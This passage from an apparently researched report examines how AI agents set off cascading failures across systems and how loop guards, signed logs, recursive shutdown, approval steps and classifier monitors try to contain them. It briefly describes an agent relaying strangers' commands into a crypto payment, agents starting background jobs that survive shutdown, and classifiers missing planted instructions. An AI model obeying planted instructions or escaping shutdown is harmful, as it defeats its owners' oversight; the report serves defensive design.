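
### Is there one right answer?

Tracing an effect is difficult partly because researchers define the decisive step differently. Suppose a planning agent invents a fact, and two steps later a checking agent fails to notice. Under the Who&When definition, the planner is at fault because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both answers are sensible, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to improve the planner,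 and the second to someone who pays for a checker and expects it to work.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, which language models find well when they answer the same question several times with some randomness. This is a reasonable defence of the models when engineers want ideas about what to fix, but it is less satisfying when two companies are arguing about who should refund a customer, since each can choose the explanation that blames the other.

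Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, avoids the argument by using errors that were inserted deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting a known error into a successful run, and includes only runs where that error turned success into failure. The cause is therefore much more certain than when an expert infers it from a log. But because every failure has a single inserted cause, the dataset can't be used to test cases in which no step was decisive. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

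The researchers in all these studies also have advantages that someone tracing a cascade may lack. They know that the run failed, they have a log of the whole run, and every agent in it was working on the same task. In the resolved-ticket example, someone first has to notice that two tickets that look unrelated are part of the same chain of events.

### From the agent to a responsible person

Finding the agent doesn't settle who is answerable for it. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, principal attribution, where the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. They describe three gaps: several people's agents may share one account, one agent may serve several people without recording whose task it was doing, or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to an owner.

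If both agents at the help desk share an account called "support-bot", the log can't show which of them closed the ticket. Giving each agent an employee's own account doesn't solve this, because nobody can then tell the employee's actions from the agent's, as with the Claude Code messages that appear under the user's name. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate identity, linked to a named owner, in the system the company already uses to manage staff accounts.

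They consider the necessary technology mature, and tracing an effect within one company mostly requires implementing it. Customers and suppliers can't search that company's staff directory, though, so tracing a chain across companies requires something more.

### Identifiers that outsiders can check

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as one running copy working for one user. Others who deal with the agent could use the identifier to look up information such as past incidents. Reid and colleagues also want identifiers for individual instances, because copies of the same agent may do different things.

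Agent identifiers can reduce users' privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, shops and websites can combine their records and track its user. Using a new identifier for each task makes this harder, but somebody must then keep a register linking the identifiers to their owners, and that register becomes a tempting target for attackers.

Forgery is easier to deal with, up to a point. Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so the agent should sign its messages with a secret key, which lets outsiders verify the signatures with the matching public key. But a stolen key still produces valid signatures. The altered Cline package was published with a genuine credential, so it would have passed a check of the publisher's identity.

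The hardest problem may be that the people whose agents cause the most trouble have the least reason to identify them. A bank could refuse agents without identifiers, but a help desk can't easily do that, because an email from an unidentified agent looks much like one from a customer.

### Logs that each participant signs

Companies could also keep separate logs that fit together. For each message, a participant would record and sign:

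(trace ID, time, fingerprint of the message received, fingerprint of the message sent)

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the message. If the code for the message the help desk sent matches the code for the one the customer's mail server received, both have signed for the same message, and neither can later change its account of it without being detected. They don't have to show each other the message.

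The method has several weaknesses:

- A signature proves who made an entry, not that the entry is true. A participant can also leave one out, and the gap shows only if its neighbour in the chain kept a record.
- Someone can identify a short, predictable message from its fingerprint by trying likely texts. Even without the contents, the log shows who deals with whom and when.
- Mail systems sometimes add footers or change the formatting, after which the fingerprints no longer match.
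- A company that signs a complete log may be creating evidence against itself.

The last objection can sometimes be overcome. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity, spread widely once Google's Chrome began to reject new certificates that weren't logged. Large mail providers have similar power, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email. Requiring every recipient to keep a signed log of automatic replies would be a much bigger demand, and the provider would benefit much less from it.

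### Labels that stay with the data

A trace ID travels with a request, whereas an origin label travels with the data. The usual rule is that a result inherits the labels of everything used to make it:

labels(result) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

If the help desk labeled the automatic reply "outside email", the second agent's answer would carry that label too, and so would a report that quotes the answer. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks origins in this way and checks them before an agent uses a tool. The checks are meant to stop planted instructions, but the labels could also help an investigator.

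With language models, the rule produces too many labels. An agent that reads 50 documents and writes one sentence has to attach 50 labels to it, because no one can reliably tell which document the sentence came from. After a few hops, nearly everything may have nearly every label. Such excess labeling is safe when the labels are used to block dangerous actions, but it makes them nearly useless for finding a cause.

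Labels are also easy to lose. Content Credentials is a standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin, but a screenshot of a picture doesn't include that information, and many websites remove it on upload. Although a signature can expose a forged label, it can't restore a missing one, so the absence of a label doesn't prove anything about origin. Labels can also reveal too much. Marking a reply as drawing on a medical file discloses something even if the reply's text is harmless, and a company worried about this has a good reason to remove the labels itself.

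### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how far commercial agents support any of this. The broadest public source is the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue. Its 2025 edition, which Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, covers 30 agents and draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. They found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. For most of the agents, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

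An undocumented feature may still exist, and business customers often get logs and technical details that the public doesn't. The index also doesn't test whether an identifier is passed along through a chain of several systems. A company that buys a support agent would have to ask the vendor whether the agent sends a trace ID with its tool calls and whether each running copy has its own identity. The company could then close a test ticket, with automatic replies turned on at the receiving end, and see how much of the chain it can trace.

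## Can a cascade be prevented or stopped?

A test ticket can show the company how far its chain runs, and the company then has to decide where to break it. Breaking any one link stops a loop. In the resolved-ticket example, the company controls every link except the customer's mailbox, so it can end the loop without the customer's help. A chain that only runs outwards is harder to stop, because the company can't control what has already left its systems.

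### Before the first hop

Removing an agent's permission to change a ticket's status prevents it from triggering the notice, but also from doing its job. A common compromise is to let the agent request a change and have a simpler program carry it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes this arrangement for its AI workflows, where the agent has read-only access. To open an issue, the agent writes a request in a fixed format, and a separate job with permission to write issues opens it. By default, GitHub allows one new issue per run.

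Restricting an agent's permissions limits what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do directly, but not what its permitted outputs trigger. GitHub notes that these outputs may publish content or merge pull requests automatically, and a merge could start a release. Permissions can also have unintended gaps. Cline's triage bot had no permission to publish software, but it shared temporary files with a workflow that did.

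Fixed formats also help when agents send each other work. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, which doesn't mention a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields would show what was missing, and the booking agent could ask for it.

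They consider such forms among the most effective technical measures and cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That figure doesn't show how many of those failures the forms would prevent. The forms wouldn't help with the resolved ticket, because a ticket status is already a fixed value and the customer's holiday reply will always be free text.

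An agent should also not treat another machine's text as permission to act. Reid and colleagues use the security term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it. They recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, especially after a handoff, delay or retry, and giving each delegate only the permissions its task needs. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a simple version, in which GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, acts on a comment on its pull request only if the comment mentions @copilot and comes from someone with write access.

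But that rule would not have stopped the Bankrbot payment, because Grok's reply tagged Bankrbot and came from the account that controlled the wallet. Checking which account sent a command isn't enough if the account belongs to a machine that repeats what strangers tell it to. To prevent the payment, Bankr needed its old rule of ignoring Grok altogether.

### Loop guards in email

Email had reply loops long before AI agents, and its main loop guard is a label. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set out a standard also known as RFC 3834. It defines a header line called Auto-Submitted, which can have three values:

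| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no | A person sent the message | A customer's question |
| auto-generated | A program sent it, but not in direct response to another message | The "resolved" notice |
| auto-replied | A program sent it in direct response to another message | The holiday reply, or the second agent's answer |

An automatic responder should not answer a message whose Auto-Submitted header has any value other than "no". If the help desk labels its notice and the customer's mailbox follows the standard, the mailbox sends no reply and the chain stops. If the notice has no label, the holiday reply should still arrive marked "auto-replied", and the help desk can use that mark to avoid starting the second agent.

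Moore also recommends that a mailbox send the same holiday notice to the same sender at most once every seven days. This would slow the holiday loop to about one round a week per customer. But some help desks use a different return address for each ticket, and a mailbox might treat each address as a new sender.

The standard has a stricter rule that automatic responders must not answer messages with an empty return address. The company could send its notices this way, but then it wouldn't hear about failed deliveries.

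These rules work only if both sides use software that follows them. An agent that writes from an employee's ordinary mailbox may well send its messages without the label. A help desk can also apply the rules too strictly and discard all automatic mail, in which case it will miss a warning from a customer's monitoring system. It could still break the loop by opening a ticket for such mail without sending an automatic answer.

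The Auto-Submitted header doesn't count how many automatic messages came before. An earlier draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, included a count that rose as programs answered each other so that the recipient could end the exchange, but Moore's version left it out.

Mail servers keep count of relays by adding a "Received" line each time they pass on a message. The standard for mail delivery suggests rejecting messages that have too many of these lines, and the limit is normally at least 100. This stops a single message from circling between forwarding addresses, but it doesn't stop the holiday loop, because every automatic reply is a new message and its count starts again.

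### Loop guards on GitHub

GitHub guards against workflow loops by checking which credential was used to cause an event. Each workflow run gets a temporary credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with this token don't start another workflow. For example, if a workflow uses this token to label an issue, workflows triggered by labels don't start. They do start if it uses a personal access token instead.

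There are two exceptions:

- A direct request to start a workflow always works. GitHub calls these events workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch.
- Opening, updating or reopening a pull request creates a workflow run, but the run waits until someone with write access approves it.

GitHub introduced the approval step for pull requests in June 2026 because the loop guard had stopped pull requests from GitHub's automation account from starting the workflows that test code. As a result, people could accidentally merge untested changes (GitHub, *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). Companies that run GitHub on their own servers may still have the old rule, since a version of the manual for them lists only the exception for direct requests.

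GitHub also makes workflows wait for approval when Copilot changes code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this slows down testing, and since March administrators have been able to turn off the requirement. It remains on by default, and GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

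An agent that works through a user's own account may bypass both safeguards. For example, Anthropic's scheduled tasks make commits under the user's name, so GitHub would presumably start the same workflows for those commits as for the user's own.

### Counting calls in AWS Lambda

Lambda, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, runs short programs called functions when events occur. If a function sends its result to the same queue that triggered it, the result triggers the function again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes a guard against this that is on by default. Lambda counts the function's calls in a tracing header that travels with the event. After about 16 calls to the same function in one chain, Lambda blocks the next call.

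The guard's coverage has grown slowly. AWS (2023) introduced it for loops through two messaging services, SQS and SNS. AWS (2024) added the storage service S3, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions at the end of August. The guard now also covers custom event buses in EventBridge and functions that call each other directly. It doesn't cover loops through other services, such as the database DynamoDB, or functions that use an outdated AWS software library.

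A limit on the number of hops restricts how long a chain can get, but not how many events it can contain. If the count follows each branch separately and each call causes R more, a limit of 16 allows

1 + R + R² + … + R¹⁵

calls in total. That is 16 calls when R is 1, about 87 when R is 1.2, and 65,535 when R is 2. The holiday loop can double each round, so a limit of 16 would be far too high for it. A limit of two or three would make more sense, because a help desk has little reason to answer an automatic reply to its own automatic message.

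Some loops are intentional. For example, a function might fetch a long list one page at a time and start itself again for each page. Lambda would stop it after about 16 pages, even though nothing is wrong. AWS lets owners turn off loop detection for such functions but recommends avoiding these designs.

### Repeated requests

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions when a program resends a request because it never received an answer, a case where loop guards don't help. The sender creates a unique code for the action and includes it in every attempt. The receiving service saves the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the saved result without repeating the action. The payment company Stripe, for instance, accepts such keys so that a retry doesn't charge a customer twice.

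In the resolved-ticket example, a key would keep the customer from getting the second agent's answer twice when the help desk's confirmation gets lost. The loop would also be less likely to grow, because the ticket would lead to two messages instead of three.

An action must keep the same key when the agent retries it. If the agent's software creates a new key each time the model calls the tool, the help desk will treat a repeated call as a new answer. The software could avoid this by making the key from the ticket number and the step in the task. But the key stops only duplicates. It would not stop the holiday loop, where each ticket is new and so each answer has a new key.

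A retry budget limits how many retries a program can send in total. Google's chapter on cascading failures gives the example of 60 retries a minute for each process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. The chapter also describes three layers of software whose retries could turn one click into 64 database requests. If each layer could send only one retry for every ten new requests, the average would be at most about 1.3 database requests per click (1.1³).

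The budget also helps an overloaded server recover. In the earlier example, where a server with a limit of 10,000 requests a second gets 9,000 from users, allowing one retry for every ten requests would keep the total to at most 9,900. But an agent needs a budget that covers the model's own repeated tool calls, which the software library may otherwise count as new requests.

### Rate limits and circuit breakers

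A rate limit restricts how often a program can act, whether or not its requests succeed. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* shows how to limit a workflow to five runs an hour. Owners can also make a workflow stop running after a set time, such as 48 hours, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*. Together, these settings would allow about 240 runs.

GitHub also limits high-risk outputs per run "to prevent exponential growth". Suppose an owner uses a token that lets one workflow start another. If each run can open only one issue and each issue starts only one run, the branching ratio can't exceed 1. The number of issues can't grow exponentially, but the workflow can keep opening them one after another until it reaches the time limit.

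Rate limits work poorly against slow loops. A limit of five actions an hour would probably not have stopped the booksellers' price rises or the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux. Limiting the whole exchange would work better, for example by requiring a person to review it after ten automatic messages to the same customer.

A software circuit breaker usually measures failures. While it is "closed", requests pass through. If too many fail, it "opens" and rejects new requests immediately, which gives the receiving service time to recover. After a pause it becomes "half-open" and lets a test request through. If that succeeds, the breaker closes again.

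By default, the circuit breaker in Netflix's Hystrix library opened when at least 20 requests had arrived within ten seconds and half of them had failed, then tried again after five seconds. Netflix stopped actively developing Hystrix in 2018.

Such a breaker wouldn't detect the holiday loop, because every email arrives and every ticket opens correctly. The company would need to measure something else, such as new tickets per customer per hour. Stock exchanges can use prices, but a help desk has to choose its own measure and may choose one that misses the next problem. Like the checker that Xie and colleagues tested, the breaker must also block the problem, not just detect it.

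### Stopping a chain that is already running

When staff notice a cascade, they may want to switch off the agent that started it. In the resolved-ticket example this does nothing, because the first agent finished its work with the status change. Other obvious choices also leave part of the chain running:

| What staff stop | What continues |
|---|---|
| The first agent | The whole loop |
| The second agent's current runs | New tickets start new runs, and acknowledgements still go out |
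| The trigger that starts the second agent | Current runs finish and send their answers, and acknowledgements still go out |
| All automatic outgoing email | Replies to earlier messages still open tickets, but the customer's mailbox gets nothing new to answer |

Holding outgoing email is therefore the best first step here. The full order might be:

1. Hold automatic messages before they leave the company.
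2. Turn off the triggers that start new runs.
3. Stop the agents that are still running, including any delegates, and withdraw their access.
4. Set aside the events waiting in queues, but don't delete them.
5. Fix the rule that caused the loop, then release a few events and check what happens before releasing the rest.

This sequence is based on the structure of the example, not on a test. If an agent is itself deleting files or making payments, staff should withdraw its access first. Either way, it is safer to stop the activity before trying to repair the system. Knight's technicians made the losses worse by changing the software while it was still sending orders.

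The queued events in step 4 may include real customer questions and evidence of what went wrong, but they can also restart the cascade. When Lambda blocks a looping function, an SQS queue may keep sending it the same message until the message reaches the queue's retry limit. The queue can then move the message to a "dead-letter queue", which holds messages that a program couldn't process. AWS warns against using a dead-letter queue that also triggers the function, because that creates another loop.

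AWS instructs customers with a looping function to set the number of copies that may run to zero, disable the trigger and fix the code. Lambda blocks the looping call and updates a monitoring metric immediately, but its warning email can take up to 3.5 hours, so a company that relies on the email may not know for hours that part of its system has stopped. Lambda sends at most one such email per function every 24 hours.

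### Delegates that outlive their supervisor

Some agents can start other agents and give them part of a task. If staff stop only the supervising agent, its delegates may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to all its delegates.

This works only if the supervisor can still send the signal, which it can't do if it has crashed. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend a time limit on each agent, and limits on the number of agents, their requests and the resources they use.

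A delegate's time limit should end no later than its supervisor's. If every agent instead gets a full hour from when it starts, an agent that starts a delegate in its 59th minute almost doubles the time available, and the delegate can do the same. The platform also needs a limit on the total number of agents, which can grow quickly. If one agent starts three delegates, each of those starts three more, and so on for four rounds, there are 121 agents in total.

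A shutdown can also leave ordinary programs running. One that covers only agents would have missed the scheduled job and the two background programs that Flux and Ash set up in *Agents of Chaos*. A company can find such programs more easily if it lists every job an agent creates alongside the agent.

Withdrawing access is a useful second safeguard if services check permissions at each action. Reid and colleagues point out that a change in permissions has to interrupt a task already under way. Otherwise, a delegate that proved its identity an hour ago might continue until it finishes.

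### Who can apply each measure?

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers, according to how much governance the agents have in common.

Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. It can set permissions, require fixed formats, add idempotency keys and shut everything down in any order. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can wrongly place themselves in this tier. When a customer starts using an agent, a system designed for human customers gains an agent that the company doesn't control. The company in the resolved-ticket example might make this mistake because both agents belong to it, but the holiday reply has a similar effect to a customer's agent, although it comes from a much simpler program.

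Under "federated governance", several organisations follow shared rules, which they either agree on themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but follows one international framework. The organisations could agree on a message format that carries a hop count, a maximum number of automatic replies, and a contact who can pause each side.

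Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and the suppliers currently use human negotiators. If suppliers began to use agents too, a limit on the number of offers would be easy to put in the contract but hard to add during a runaway negotiation.

GitHub's token rule works in much the same way. GitHub can apply it to many organisations because they all use its platform. AWS can count calls for the same reason, but the count stops being useful when a chain leaves the services AWS supports.

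In open environments, no central authority governs all the agents. Each organisation can limit what it sends and decide what it will react to, and voluntary standards can help if enough people adopt them. For example, email's Auto-Submitted label can stop the loop between the company and the customer's mail provider if both use it, even though they never signed an agreement. Recursive shutdown doesn't work here because a stranger's agent has no obligation to obey a stop signal, and it probably shouldn't, since an attacker could send one.

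### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards can block useful work. Suppose a help desk gets 10,000 emails a day, of which 20 are holiday replies. A filter that recognises 95% of the holiday replies and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would block 19 holiday replies and about 100 real messages. More than four fifths of the blocked messages would come from customers who needed an answer. Checking for the Auto-Submitted label should produce far fewer mistakes than guessing from the text, but only when the sender has used the label. A company that relies on guesses should send doubtful messages to a person instead of deleting them.

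Human approval causes delay, and it may become a weak safeguard when there is too much to approve. If agents open 90 pull requests a day and staff can properly review 60, 150 are waiting after five days. Staff may then start approving them without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when a reviewer's workload exceeds it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to check whether reviewers catch them.

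A circuit breaker can turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose a help desk stores its customers' records in four databases and one fails, causing a quarter of requests to fail. A single breaker that trips when 20% of requests fail would cut off all four databases, including the three that still work. A separate breaker for each database would avoid this.

Amazon engineer Marc Brooker has argued that circuit breakers are hard to test and can slow recovery, and he suggests limiting retries instead. A breaker can also give attackers an easy way to shut a system down. For example, if a help desk closes after receiving 500 automatic replies in an hour, an attacker could close it by sending that many.

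### Which measures have people tested?

Many of these measures are in daily use, but that isn't the same as evidence of how well they prevent cascades that involve AI agents:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Read-only agents with a separate writing step | In use on GitHub, though the detailed specification was still a working draft in October 2026 |
| Auto-Submitted label | A published email standard since 2004, but it depends on voluntary use |
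| GitHub's token rule and Lambda's call limit | In use by default, but the documentation doesn't show how many loops they stop or how often they stop useful work |
| Idempotency keys, retry budgets and circuit breakers | Long established in ordinary software, which doesn't show how well they work when a model decides to try again |
| Checking claims between agents | Tested by Xie and colleagues in simulated teams |
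| Holding irreversible actions until a job is complete | Tested by Mohammadi and colleagues with deliberately failed jobs |
| Fixed message formats, recursive shutdown and limits on delegates | Recommended by Reid and colleagues on the basis of other people's research |

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is the working draft in the table. It had reached version 1.29.8 by 1 October, so a company that relies on its details should expect them to change.

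Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a controlled environment by introducing faults, such as delayed responses and unavailable delegates. For the resolved ticket, the company could set up a test mailbox that answers every message and count the tickets this opens. It could then deliver the same event twice, or stop a supervisor and count the agents still running ten minutes later. These tests take little effort and would show whether the company's own safeguards work on the links it controls, but not how a customer's mail server behaves.

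## How should a step be rated when other systems react to it?

Many safeguards depend on someone deciding in advance which steps are dangerous. An agent's owner might let it read files freely, delay its outgoing emails and require a person's approval for deletions. Such rules usually sort actions by type, and a common test is whether the action can be reversed. But that depends on the system the agent is acting in. Changing a ticket's status is easy to reverse on a help desk with no triggers, and much harder on the one in the resolved-ticket example.

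### One file in four places

Suppose an agent writes a file with a new price list. The command is the same each time, apart from the location.

| Where the agent writes the file | What may react | What may remain after the agent deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private scratch folder | Nothing | Nothing, or a backup copy |
| Folder that starts a build | A build pipeline, which may release the new prices | The release, and a second build that the deletion started |
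| Shared folder that other agents read | Any agent that reads the file in the meantime | Quotes already sent to customers, and entries in the agents' notes |
| Public repository | Automated workflows, and anyone who copies the file | Other people's copies, and the old version in the repository's history |

Deleting the file fully undoes the step only in the scratch folder. In the build folder, it depends on timing. If the build takes five minutes and releases the prices at the end, staff have five minutes to cancel it. The shared folder is harder to judge because reading a file often leaves no record, so the company may not know whether any agents have used the prices. In the public repository, what the file contains matters most. A correction mostly fixes a wrong price, but the company has to replace any password in the file.

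Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on when and where it happens. An accurate label for the build folder would be "reversible for the next five minutes".

Some products already let owners treat the same action differently in different settings. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, includes a case study of Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, CodeBuddy requires approval before it edits files, but owners can change this for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site and stricter ones for a project with access to a deployment pipeline, though owners can only follow this advice if they know the pipeline is there.

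### A rating from five questions

The rating below is an illustration, not a tested method. It starts with five questions about a step in its setting:

1. What reacts to the step, directly or further along the chain?
2. Is that list complete?
3. How long does the company have before the commit point?
4. Who can reverse each effect?
5. How large is the plausible worst case?

Giving each answer points and adding them up would be a mistake, because a long delay before sending could then make up for an unlimited number of emails. A simple set of rules avoids this:

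| Answers | Rating | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The list is incomplete and nothing limits the worst case | Unrated | Nothing in this setting yet |
| The company can reverse every effect alone, or the worst case is small | Low | Act |
| Reversal needs outside help or is impossible, and the worst case is moderate | Medium | Act after a delay that leaves time for a check |
| Reversal needs outside help or is impossible, and the worst case is large | High | Ask a person who can see the list of reactions |

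Each company would have to choose its own amounts, for example less than $50 for "small" and more than $5,000 for "large". For the resolved ticket, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer for the status change |
|---|---|
| What reacts? | The notification rule, then the customer's mailbox, the rules for new tickets and the second agent |
| Is the list complete? | Perhaps for the help desk, if an administrator has checked it, but not for the mailbox |
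| How long before the commit point? | Ten seconds, if the help desk holds outgoing email for that long |
| Who can reverse each effect? | The company can reopen or close its tickets, but nobody can make the customer unread an email |
| How large is the worst case? | 1,023 new tickets after ten rounds, and still growing |

The last answer assumes that the holiday loop starts with one ticket and doubles every round, as in the earlier example. At an invented cost of 50 cents per ticket, the loop costs about $500 by the tenth round. Nothing stops it after that, so the status change is unrated.

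Now suppose the help desk stops sending automatic messages to a customer after the third in one day, counting the second agent's answers. Three messages can draw at most three replies, so the worst case is three tickets, or $1.50. The rating falls to low, although the company knows no more about the mailbox than before and hasn't changed the agent. Under this limit, a customer with several real questions may have to wait for a member of staff.

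The rating also has to allow for repetition. An agent with a faulty instruction could close 1,000 tickets in an afternoon, and if each closure triggered three new tickets, the total cost would be $1,500. The owner should base the rating on the largest batch of tickets the agent could close before somebody noticed.

### When nobody knows what reacts

An empty list of reactions may mean that no system reacts or that nobody has checked. The company can test this by writing a harmless file and watching what happens, but a few tests may miss a rare reaction, and they could all miss a rule that runs only at the end of the month.

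The company can also move the action to a place it understands better. For example, the agent could save its price list in a private folder, and a person could publish it. Or the company could limit the worst case, as with the three messages. If none of this is practical, the agent should stop.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US cyber security agency CISA and other agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. IMDA suggests blocking new kinds of action for which the company has no approval policy. Both defaults depend on the software detecting that something is new or uncertain. If a colleague adds a trigger to a familiar folder, the agent's next write there will look as routine as the last. The steps that can set off a trigger should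 therefore also be rated again when someone adds or changes it.

### What existing schemes count

Some schemes rate the agent rather than the step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's environment. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. This avoids the cost and risk of a trial, but code that writes to a folder doesn't normally list the other programs watching that folder.

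Such ratings help compare agents, but an agent at any level could write to any of the four locations. TinyFish, a technology company, similarly argues in a blog post that an autonomy rating measures how much freedom a company has given its agent, while how serious a mistake is depends on where the action takes effect.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rates actions individually. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests to use a tool) made by customers' agents running on Anthropic's models. Claude assessed each call using its context, such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and rated only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

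That figure probably misses many effects further down a chain. Anthropic acknowledges that it had to analyse the calls in isolation and could see little of the systems its customers had built around them. A change of ticket status or a file write that starts a release could easily look reversible. But the figure probably also counts some simulated actions that had no real effects.

The 0.8% is also a share of calls rather than tasks. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve many file edits. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, a task with 50 calls would have about a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of tasks with an irreversible call may be lower, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

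IMDA takes more account of what follows an action. Its list of risk factors includes reversibility, and it notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers "downstream obligations", such as a contract or sale. The list also includes both access to outside systems and feedback loops between agents. Yet its example of an easily reversed action is scheduling a meeting, because the agent can reschedule it. Calendar software often emails everyone invited, and rescheduling the meeting won't cancel a flight that one of them may already have booked.

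One of IMDA's case studies has a similar gap. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, rated its IT tickets by three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It put 60% of tickets in the lowest tier, which includes password resets and access requests, and described these as fully reversible. If the agent grants access by mistake, the company can easily revoke it, but the user may already have copied the files.

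The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they provide no scale for doing so. Their closest advice on how other systems might react is in an appendix on preparing to use agents, which recommends adding only components that the owner fully understands, including the "possible external effects and processes that it may trigger". This check is useful before deployment, but it covers a component as a whole, and the same file-writing tool can be harmless in one folder and risky in another.

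### A person at selected steps

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give as examples resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which steps need approval. The best argument for this approach is that a few checkpoints can stop the worst mistakes before the commit point without slowing everything else. A person may also know something that isn't in the system, for instance that a customer has just complained by phone.

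The main weakness is that the reviewer may see the proposed action but not the systems it touches. The newsletter Bashmatica describes an Anthropic product that uses the same approve button for steps that vary greatly in how easy they are to reverse. In its example, a catering firm sends a contract to a venue for electronic signature. The venue gets a notification, its legal staff may get a calendar entry, and the contract can take effect whenever the venue signs, but the caterer sees only the button. A reviewer of the resolved ticket would likewise see a correct invoice and a sensible status, and approve the change.

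A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A review is worth its cost if

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the step causes harm, L is the loss, d is the share of harmful steps the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose p is 1%, L is $500 and c is $1. A reviewer who catches half the harmful steps saves $2.50 per review on average. One who can't see the reactions and catches 5% saves 25 cents, less than the review costs.

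Better approval requests would help. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and points out side effects, but only those it can identify.

Reviewers also change their habits with experience. According to Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues against rules that require approval for every action. That argument is weaker when approval is required only at a few selected checkpoints. Monitoring also works only if people can react in time, and a ten-second delay on outgoing email gives them very little time.

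### Technical limits instead of approval

Anthropic offers an "auto mode" in which a classifier model, instead of a person, decides which actions to allow or block. Cursor also uses a classifier, but only for a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments cover many of the others. A technical limit isn't subject to fatigue, and it can take effect within the ten seconds that a person would probably miss. A fixed limit, such as three messages per customer, works even when nobody knows which systems will react.

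A classifier can have the same blind spot as a human reviewer, though. Anthropic's classifier is meant to catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user wanted, but the user wanted the ticket closed. Cursor's classifier can inspect the agent's workspace before deciding, which might reveal a build rule but not a customer's automatic holiday reply.

Classifiers can also be inconsistent. Cursor looked for cases that its classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others, and found that unclear instructions were usually the cause. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the programmer Simon Willison remains unconvinced by auto mode's protection against planted instructions. Fixed limits are more predictable, and IMDA generally prefers them to instructions in a prompt. But somebody has to choose what to limit, and a limit on messages won't prevent a wrong payment.

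### Staying out of unmapped settings

A strict position is to keep agents out of any setting where the owner doesn't know what will react. The appendix by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leans toward this position, and they also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD applies a version of the idea: by default, it confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, go further and argue against developing fully autonomous agents.

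The argument against deploying an agent where other systems react to its outputs is that a reviewer can't assess a reaction nobody has told them about, and a designer may not think to limit it. A company that waits can still deploy the agent later, but it may never recover a deleted database or a payment.

Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid almost any agent that sends email, since no company can map its customers' mailboxes. The company's staff and its ordinary notification rule already email those mailboxes every day. Confining an agent to one platform doesn't isolate it either, because the platform's webhooks may send its changes to other systems. A more workable rule would require a complete map of the company's own systems and a limit on whatever leaves them.

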